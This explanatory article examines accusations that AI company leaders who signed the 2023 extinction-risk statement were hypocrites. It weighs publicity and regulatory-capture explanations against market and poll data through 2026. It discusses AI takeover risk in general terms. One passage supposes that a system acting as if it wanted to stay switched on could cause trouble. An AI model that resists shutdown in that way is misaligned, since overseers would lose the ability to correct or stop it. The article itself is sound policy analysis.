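# The hypocrisy charge against AI executives who warned of extinction

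## What the executives signed in 2023 and what they were accused of

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence warning about the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI). Several hundred people signed it. Most were academics, but they also included the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their companies kept building more powerful systems, and within two days critics were calling the executives hypocrites.

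The dispute was still going on more than three years later. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not yet know how to make it safe.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement, for short) is a single sentence of 22 words. The signers call for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. They hoped the statement would "open up discussion" and create "common knowledge" of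 how many experts and public figures shared that concern.

Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent researchers, and that it then reached the large AI developers, where some employees signed. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their worries only in private. Roose counted more than 350 signatures on the first day.

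Besides the three chief executives, the industry signers included Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, headed the list. Hinton had left Google earlier that month so he could talk more freely about the dangers.

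The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that leaders from Meta had not signed. Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was not on the list, and the AI critic Gary Marcus was not on it at first, as The Decoder noted. Elon Musk did not sign either. *AI poses 'risk of extinction,' warn European tech luminaries* (TNW, 2023) called him "a notable absentee" because he had long been raising the alarm. The much longer list that the Center for AI Safety displayed in October 2024 still did not include him, although it included two co-founders of his AI company, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. It also did not include Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The chief executives who signed mostly ran specialist AI developers, and the heads of the giant companies that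 owned or financed some of those developers did not join them. The common 2023 summary "Big Tech warns of extinction" is therefore slightly inaccurate.

It is unclear why Musk is missing from the list of signatories. Readers of *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on an effective altruism forum, guessed that the organisers had not asked him because he is controversial.

### The companies and what they were building

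OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this kind of AI to the general public when it was released in November 2022. Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory. Google formed it weeks before the statement by merging the London firm DeepMind with one of its own research teams. Anthropic makes the Claude models. *Artificial intelligence leaders warn of risk of extinction from AI* (2023), a Bloomberg report reproduced by MacDailyNews, describes it as a startup "co-founded by OpenAI veterans". The fourth company in the dispute is xAI, which makes the Grok models. Musk incorporated it in March 2023.

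All four compete to build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Such a model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the developer has the program predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text. After each batch, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. Scaling means repeating this process with more parameters, data and computation. Developers do this because they have found that larger training runs tend to produce more capable models.

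Computation is the easiest of these quantities to count. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* estimated that training PaLM, then Google's largest language model, took about 10²⁴ operations. A human brain, which the newsletter estimated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs about the same number in its first thirty years. When critics complain that the executives "kept building", they mostly mean larger training runs like this one.

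### The pause letter

Two months before the extinction statement, a different non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter dated 22 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety rules, under outside audit, strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm that AI causes.

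The demand was narrower than much of the press coverage suggested. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. Only the largest training runs would stop. These could be defined by a limit on total computation, which most researchers treat as a good proxy for the resulting model's power.

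Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures a week after the letter's date, and by 5 May the Institute had 27,565. Musk, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported in *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* that the letter had no support from executives at the major AI companies. A few people in the industry did sign, including three DeepMind researchers and Emad Mostaque, the head of the smaller developer Stability AI. Mostaque later signed the extinction statement too.

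The letter quoted OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of the computation they used for new models, and added, "We agree. That point is now." Altman objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*).

The difference that matters most for the hypocrisy charge is that the pause letter called on developers to stop for six months, while the extinction statement called for a "global priority" and named no action for governments or the signers themselves. Hendrycks told Roose that this omission was deliberate, because people who agree about the danger disagree about the remedy, and a list of thirty interventions "dilutes the message". Meyer argued, less kindly, that the short version attracted Altman and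 Anthropic's leaders because it made their products sound powerful without committing them to anything that might restrict them later. Both explanations can be true, because a text vague enough to unite people who disagree about remedies is also easy for an executive to sign.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei therefore did not break the extinction statement by training another model. They had not promised to stop or asked anyone else to. A signer of the pause letter who started a larger training run in April 2023 would have been much harder to defend. Any conflict between the three executives' conduct and their signatures has to depend on a view, not included in the statement, about what a person who fears extinction ought to do.

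### First reactions

The accusations came from the left and the right at about the same time, and in places they were nearly identical.

Vice joked in the headline of *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'* that the signers were "Trying to Find the Guy Who Did This". The critics in the article were concerned about harms AI was already causing, such as bias, surveillance and exploitative labour. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, thought the warning let firms like OpenAI steer attention away from data consent, the legality of their systems and the false information those systems produce. The linguist Emily Bender called it "a media stunt" that made the technology look "way more powerful and effective than it is". Vice added that a week earlier Altman had talked of OpenAI leaving the European Union over its planned AI law, which was hard to reconcile with his calls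 for regulation.

NewsBusters, which belongs to the conservative Media Research Center, published *HYPOCRISY! Big Tech Warns of 'Extinction' Risk…Continue Developing AI* (2023) on 1 June. The center's Michael Morris said that such warnings mean "very little if their actions do not follow their words". The article's best evidence was a recent blog post in which Hassabis promised that the new Google DeepMind would reach an AI-improved future "faster". Other parts were careless. For example, one sentence counted Hinton among those pushing ahead with AI development while also describing him as a former Google employee.

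*A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a 'Risk of Extinction'*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, accepted the warning as sincere from the academics and ethicists who had signed, but not from the executives, who were "rapidly deploying" the technology they called a threat to civilisation. The post also quoted Martin Peers of The Information, a technology news site, who suggested that AI scientists should stop trying to frighten everyone and work on a solution to "the problem they have wrought".

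Writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) pointed out that people make AI, unlike a tsunami, and asked, without offering an answer, why they would release and keep improving something they fear this much. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the Bulletin in 1945, and in CJR's *Q&A* (2023) an interviewer suggested to its editor, John Mecklin, that they too had sounded the alarm about their own invention. Mecklin did not think this made the magazine inconsistent, and he thought the AI warnings would be useful if they got governments to act. The parallel helps the executives less than it may seem to, because the Bulletin's founders spoke up after their bomb had been built and used, while the executives were warning about systems they still intended to make.

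One doubter, the security expert Bruce Schneier, had signed the statement himself. Two days later, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he "should also learn not to sign on to group statements".

### Three accusations in one word

"Hypocrisy" did a lot of work in these reactions. Critics used it, often within a single paragraph, for three accusations that need different evidence. (Philosophers disagree about which of them deserves the name.)

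One accusation is that the executives' words and deeds conflict. Morris made it and Goudarzi hinted at it. The signatures and the training runs are both public, so it can be tested without knowing what the executives privately thought. But the critic needs a premise linking the two, for the reason given above. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) offers the premise that if the industry leaders think existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. Lazar and colleagues suspected, however, that most signers thought runaway AI was still some way off. For someone who thinks that, training next year's model need not contradict the warning, though the conflict grows the closer they believe the danger is.

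Pixel Envy accuses the executives of not meaning what they signed. Their conduct is evidence of this, but only indirect evidence. A doctor who smokes usually still believes that smoking causes cancer. To show disbelief, a critic would want to know what the executives said in private, or before they had anything to sell, and whether they ever gave up something valuable because of the risk.

Luccioni and Bender accused the companies of using the warning to protect their business. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, wondered whether it was connected to the executives' calls for regulation, since Facebook had once asked for rules and was then included when legislators wrote them. But a company can profit from a warning that is true and that its chief executive sincerely believes, so evidence that the company stood to benefit does not establish why the executive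 signed.

Any of the three can be true without the others. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff nearly showed this by accident. *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, in Popular Science, reported that he had dismissed the statement in an essay as "a form of bluffing". He then answered "They mean well. Most of them." when the magazine asked him for a short verdict on the signers.

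The three accusations draw on four explanations of why the executives signed and kept building. The first is that the warning was publicity, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. The second is that the executives wanted regulation that their own companies could comply with but smaller rivals could not. The third is that they meant the warning and that their reason for continuing is sound, namely that somebody will build the technology anyway and a careful developer is better than a careless one. The fourth is that they meant the warning and that this makes their conduct worse, since they are knowingly building something they believe could kill everyone.

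## The view that the warnings promote the product

Companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick report warning that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, with an animation of burning trucks and a note that Ford can do nothing about it while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Newport thinks some AI companies have been communicating this way, and calls it "doom trolling".

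Anyone who thinks the extinction statement was advertising has to explain why a warning that would ruin Ford should help OpenAI. They usually answer that a truck that catches fire is a worse truck, whereas an AI system able to overpower humanity would have to be extremely good at planning, persuading people and breaking into computers, and customers would pay for those abilities. Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, made the point with a joke: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails".

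### How a warning could sell

On this view, a chief executive's warning that the product may become powerful enough to kill everyone would work as a sales pitch. The audience cannot check the claim, but it is more believable than a boast because the executive seems to be speaking against the company's interest. Investors who believe it have a reason to pay for abilities that do not exist yet, which matters because AI is hugely expensive and its business model is still speculative, as Serazio (2026) points out in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Engineers who believe it have a reason to apply, since no other job could be as important. Journalists get a story, which gives the company free coverage. Jones (2026), writing for the campaign group Pull the Plug, complains in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that other companies would pay dearly for a tenth of the space.

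The distraction argument, which Luccioni made against the extinction statement, adds that editors and legislators have limited time, so the time they spend on a future superintelligence leaves less for present harms. This is separate from the claim that warnings impress investors, because a warning could have either effect without the other.

The idea is older than ChatGPT. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* traces it to the backlash against social media, when Joseph Bernstein argued that alarm about disinformation supported Facebook's sales pitch. People who blamed the consultancy Cambridge Analytica for Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 victory were also, without meaning to, telling advertisers that Facebook could change minds on a huge scale. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech called the general pattern "criti-hype", which he defined as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such criticism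 or alarm accepts and spreads a company's claims about its product's power. Vinsel's definition does not require the critic to work for the company or intend to promote its product.

By 2023, critics were applying the idea to the companies' leaders. That March, two months before the extinction statement, Brian Merchant wrote in the Los Angeles Times that apocalyptic talk served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. When the statement came out, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Popular Science that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker also argued that it distracted from present harms. Hendrycks, whose organisation had published the statement, answered that attending only to present harms would be as reckless as ignoring them.

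### Deceit or side effect

The argument became prominent again in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI-driven extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Four days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed. Several writers called this a sales pitch, but they meant quite different things.

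Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, comes close to alleging deliberate deceit for profit in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026). Marx adds in the subtitle that tales of rogue AI win press coverage and impress potential investors. Jones is blunter and calls the predictions "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". Jones also redefines criti-hype as using exaggerated self-criticism to promote technology, which adds a motive that Vinsel's definition leaves out.

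Deceit is a poor explanation of Coxon's warnings. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Someone trying to promote the company would be unlikely to do that. But the speech is little evidence about the motives of Amodei, who was at the Nasdaq that day.

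In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He argues that the risk serves to justify the work, on the grounds that if conscientious people do not build these systems, worse people will. On this account, someone can fully believe the warning even though it makes their own job sound indispensable. Seymour also thinks the warning is confused. He argues that a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that people who predict a takeover start by describing a system as if it had goals and end up treating those goals as real causes.

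That second argument carries more weight than it may appear to. If AI really could escape human control, then a warning that made it sound powerful would be accurate, and "hype" would be the wrong word. So the publicity argument cannot show by itself that the danger is imaginary. Seymour, to his credit, argues for that separately. (The argument about goals is itself open to dispute, because a system that reliably acts as if it wanted to stay switched on could cause trouble whatever was or was not going on inside it.)

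Serazio makes a weaker claim. Coxon had insisted that the warning was not a marketing stunt, and Serazio replies that a statement can be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, sets aside whether the executives believe their warnings, because people could waste a lot of time guessing what billionaires think. Lennard considers it enough that the talk is convenient and that the people who profit from AI are probably the same people who would profit from investment in AI safety.

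The Serazio and Lennard versions are the hardest to refute, but they also give the least support to a charge of hypocrisy against Altman, Hassabis or Amodei. A critic who says only that the warnings help sell the product is no longer accusing the executives of insincerity.

Blix and Glimmer, who are critics of the industry, complain in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that their own side spends too much effort unmasking hype, including by "declaring AI doomerism advertising", and that this is a dangerously inadequate way to understand what is going on.

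### Who warns and who does not

For years, most of the companies with the most AI to sell played down the risk of extinction, though they would have had reason to emphasise it if such warnings sold AI. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea overhyped in 2018. Nadella told WIRED in June 2023, just after the extinction statement, that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals people in all areas. At the end of 2024, Musk was the only serving head of one of the largest technology companies who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Pichai's position is less clear, because he told the CBS programme 60 Minutes in April 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

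Nvidia is the most awkward case for the argument that the warnings are publicity. It makes most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stood to gain as much as almost anyone from public awe at AI, but he told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

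Zuckerberg seems to have thought that warnings of doom were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone down the warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

By 2026 the pattern was weaker. Zuckerberg still fit it. In August he published a 6,500-word essay on AI's promise, in which he expressed surprise that other developers' talk was "so filled with doom", as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*. Huang disagreed with Amodei's September call to slow down, but Nadella endorsed it within hours, as did Hassabis, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Nadella has not necessarily changed his mind about the worst case, since a chief executive can want a more careful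 pace without expecting extinction. Still, defenders of the warnings can no longer tell critics that the heads of the giants all dismiss the subject.

Defenders of the publicity argument can reasonably reply that the companies that warned were the ones that most needed to impress investors. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon already had profitable businesses and did not need to frighten anyone into funding them. OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise money based on what their models might one day do.

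If this view is right, these companies should have warned loudest when they were raising money, and the record on that is mixed. In November 2023 Altman said he did not think that humanity was going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention the possibility. A month later Amodei published some 14,000 words on how well things could go, partly to shake off a reputation as a "doomer". Both companies were growing fast and needed enormous amounts of capital, so it would have been odd to drop the warnings then if they were the best sales pitch. Amodei's September 2026 warning fits the view better, since it came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, but Altman's statement that same weekend fits it worse, since he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 and gave safety as the reason.

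Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In such commercials, AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. So the companies do not appear to think that fear of extinction sells chatbots to families, though it might still persuade investors, who are buying a share of the future product.

### What investors did

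Investors' behaviour is easier to measure, though only crudely. Amodei published his call to slow down on Saturday 12 September. On Monday 14 September, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a standard gauge of chip stocks, closed down 5.9%, its worst day since 1 July, and Nvidia closed down 3.4%, according to a Chinese market report, 罗's *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车”* (2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, fell 11%, and chip and AI hardware companies worldwide lost more than $500 billion in value, according to 第一财经's *芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒* (2026).

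If this was a sales pitch, it cost the companies that supply and finance AI developers a lot of money. But Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, rose almost 2% that morning, and Microsoft and Meta rose by about 1.5% each. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slows, the big buyers of chips can stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they have. Chip sellers would get no such benefit. On this account, traders were more concerned with how many chips would be ordered than with whether AI was as powerful as its makers feared.

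Other investors did seem to take the danger seriously. 罗 recorded that shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks each gained more than 13% that Monday, after a run of alarming demonstrations of AI models' hacking abilities. Fear may well have attracted buyers that day, but mostly to companies that sell protection from AI.

None of this isolates the effect of the warning. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and investors expected a rise in interest rates that week. OpenAI's decision not to go public could by itself explain much of SoftBank's fall. Luria doubted that a slowdown was happening, since no laboratory had announced a halt to training. Analysts at Bernstein made a similar point in 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026), saying that slowing down was not the same as pausing and that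 customers still wanted more AI chips than the industry could supply. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in September, so nobody could observe how the warning affected the value of the companies that gave it.

Anthropic published the filing for its stock offering on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The section on risks fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX, Musk's company and now a rival in AI, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risks, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

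Companies selling shares in the United States have to disclose what could go wrong, and one that leaves out a danger it has discussed in public for years risks a lawsuit. The warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are therefore weak evidence of either candour or showmanship. The length of the filing's risk section is weak evidence too. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives 69,800 words for Anthropic's section and 15,600 for Meta's, but also 50,400 for that of Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers that is not expected to cause human extinction.

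The founders' letter to prospective shareholders is better evidence for Serazio and Seymour, because the law does not require a company to discuss danger alongside its mission there. The founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and presented Anthropic as a company that exists to secure the benefits of AI and avoid the dangers. The claims of power and danger in the quoted words reinforce each other, and the letter's purpose is to sell shares. This is about as close as the record comes to a warning serving as a sales pitch, though a founder who believed every word would write the same thing.

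Investors bought 980 million Anthropic shares at $83 each despite the warning of extinction in its prospectus. The offering raised about $81 billion and was the largest on record. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The following week they fell as low as $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The warning did not change during this time, so it cannot explain the swings, and no one can say what the shares would have sold for without it. The sale shows that a company can warn of extinction in writing and still sell shares at a very high price, but not that the warning raised the price.

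On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted the decision. The shares rose about 7% at the opening and finished the day up 15.9%, at $106.45, their highest close yet. That gain is the best single figure available to anyone who suspects that safety talk is good for business. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) mentions analysts who thought the announcement had increased trust in the company.

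The same article from Seoul gives reasons for caution. Bargain hunters were buying a stock that had just fallen below its offer price, and the wider market was up, with Alphabet gaining 7.4% and the chip index 2.7%. According to AiSeek, this was also Anthropic's second double-digit rise in a row, so the recovery had begun before Amodei published anything. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. (On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.) Investors may have bought because the model seemed more capable, because the company seemed more careful, or because the shares were cheap.

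Chip stocks also moved in opposite directions in the September and November episodes. They fell sharply when executives only called for a slower pace, and rose on the day one of them announced an actual delay. Two trading days are far too few to establish a rule, but they give little support to the idea that the market regularly rewards alarm about AI.

### Public opinion and the distraction argument

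The warnings may have been a liability with the wider public. AI is unpopular in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of adults held that view and only 8% thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, cited in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026), 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who told the public for years that AI might replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed them.

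The polls do not show that executives' warnings caused this hostility, which a company that wanted customers to love its product would hardly choose. Wilkins blames AI-generated junk and the data centres that produce it, and links to an August 2026 Pew Research Center report in which young Americans, who are growing warier of AI, give jobs as their worry. Someone can dislike AI for these reasons without having heard of the extinction statement. Even if the warnings did hurt the companies, that would not settle the question of motive, since executives can misjudge their own publicity. And a message that alarms voters could still attract investors.

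The critics' own evidence complicates the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Lennard finds it suspicious that the September warnings arrived just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms. That opposition could be a motive for changing the subject, but it had also grown during three years in which extinction was seldom out of the news. Concern about extinction and concern about present harms may compete for newspaper space and still both grow among the public. The timing is also poor evidence of a plan, because the round of warnings began with Coxon's resignation, which Amodei and Altman are unlikely to have arranged.

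The September alarm also gave critics of present harms an occasion to publish. Lennard's article appeared two days after Amodei's essay, and Marx used the news to argue that the greater threat is environmental. Neither article proves that legislators were paying attention, and a crowded legislative calendar could still push out a bill on biased software. But a critic who claims this happened would need to identify hearings or proposals that legislators set aside to deal with extinction risk.

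Branko Marcetic argues that hype about AI also causes harm in a way that does not depend on distraction. His article *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) says that overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and has made people who do not know the technology more willing to accept its mistakes. Extinction warnings could contribute to this by making AI sound more capable than it is. They could also have the opposite effect, because a hospital that believes its supplier cannot control the product has a good reason not to buy it. The executives have described AI as both powerful and unreliable, and much depends on which description listeners take from the warnings.

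## The view that the signatures were a bid for favourable regulation

Two weeks before Altman signed the extinction statement, he asked the United States Senate to regulate his own industry. At a hearing on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023), he proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could "take that license away" from developers that broke its safety rules. Critics soon argued that he had a commercial motive. They said a licence would be a nuisance for OpenAI but could keep out smaller companies trying to catch up, and that lawmakers who feared extinction would be more willing to require one.

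The extinction statement contained no request for rules, so any evidence that the signatures were a bid for favourable regulation has to come from what the signers' companies asked lawmakers to do before and after the signing.

### How a company can gain from rules on itself

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry shapes rules to serve itself, or its leading firms, rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in the classic 1971 account that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors.

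In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy, which they called raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run tests, write reports and employ compliance lawyers, at a cost of $20 million a year whatever the developer's size. That is 0.2% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in revenue and 40% for a firm with $50 million. The small firm probably closes, sells itself to a bigger company or never starts. The large firm can then recover its $20 million by charging more, since its customers have fewer alternatives.

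In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how rules that favour particular businesses find political support. His example was laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists supported them because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. The two groups did not have to conspire or even meet. In the AI version, worried academics such as Hinton and Bengio are the Baptists and the chief executives are the bootleggers, though an executive who fears AI and would profit from the rules could be both.

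### What a threshold changes

The arithmetic above assumes that the small firm has to pay. If the law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, the firm with $50 million pays nothing and the firm with $10 billion still pays its $20 million, so the rule slightly favours the smaller company. The cutoff is somewhat unfair to a firm that grows from $490 million to $510 million and suddenly owes about 4% of its revenue, but that is unlikely to put it out of business.

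The best-known laws and bills on frontier models all have a threshold of this kind, based on revenue, spending or the amount of computation used in training:

| Law or bill | Developers with the heaviest duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Those that use more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train a model | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Those that use more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 |
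| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Those that spend more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes |
| European Union's AI Act | Those that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model | In force since August 2024 |

The computing threshold in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is about a hundred times the Center for AI Safety's estimate for PaLM, and a firm with $50 million in revenue could pay for a training run that large only with investors' money. If it did, it would pass the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold. *SB 53* would then require it to publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but not to have the full safety framework required of larger companies (a published policy saying which model capabilities trigger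 which safeguards). The thresholds could change, since the state's Department of Technology must review them every year, as the National Law Review notes.

The European law is a partial exception. Developers of smaller general-purpose models still have to document them and adopt a copyright policy, although the law requires less of those who release their models openly.

Thresholds protect startups but not large rivals. If Anthropic already spends $20 million a year on testing, a law requiring the same tests would add nothing to its costs, but an equally large competitor that has been skipping them would have to start paying for them. Thresholds also may not help open-source developers, who publish a model's parameters so that anyone can download and modify it, as Meta did with its LLaMA models. If a law required developers to be able to recall a dangerous model, Meta could not comply, whatever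 its revenue, because nobody can recall copies already on other people's computers.

So the simplest form of the capture charge, that safety rules would crush startups, is weak when applied to the laws legislators wrote. It was more reasonable in 2023, when none of these thresholds was law and Altman was talking about licences.

### The accusers

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made the charge most directly. On 29 October 2023 he wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and, in the next sentence, quoted by Futurism, accused them of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He expected this to lead regulators to wipe out open-source AI and leave a few companies on the American West Coast and in China in control, which he considered a catastrophe in itself. *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*,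 in The Decoder, reports that he also called it "incredibly arrogant" for the leading companies to think only they could develop AI safely.

Hassabis responded two days later in a CNBC interview, which NBC Chicago published as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim*. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he said, and he denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. The risks he listed were present harms such as deepfakes, misuse of AI by bad actors and, in the longer term, losing control of very capable systems. He argued that governments should discuss loss of control early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". This is a good reason to regulate early, but it does not answer LeCun's worry about who would be able to comply. DeepMind did have influence with policymakers, as it was advising the British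 government before an international AI summit that week.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and once taught Altman at Stanford, made a similar accusation the same month. Business Insider reported his view that some large technology companies, which he did not name, would prefer not to compete with open source and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said that lobbyists were using this fear as a weapon and that a licensing system could crush innovation.

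The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already borrowed Yandle's story in an essay published a week after the extinction statement, with a section titled "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen, 2023). *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reports that he later said on a podcast that big companies "want a government-protected cartel", with rules so elaborate that nobody could enter the business without "fleets of lawyers". He compared this to the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He believes that the banks' own lawyers and lobbyists helped write it and that it left the same giants in charge. A spokesperson for his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), would not tell Confino which AI companies he had in mind. The firm later restated the argument on its website, saying that campaigners for regulation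 include idealists who think they are protecting the public, while "the opportunists know they're protecting market share".

By 2025 the accusers were concentrating on Anthropic. That August, Nvidia criticised "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" in a statement to Lichtenberg (2025) for *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. Amodei called it an "outrageous lie" that he wanted to control the industry because he thought only he could build AI safely. In October David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory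 capture"* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended Anthropic (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

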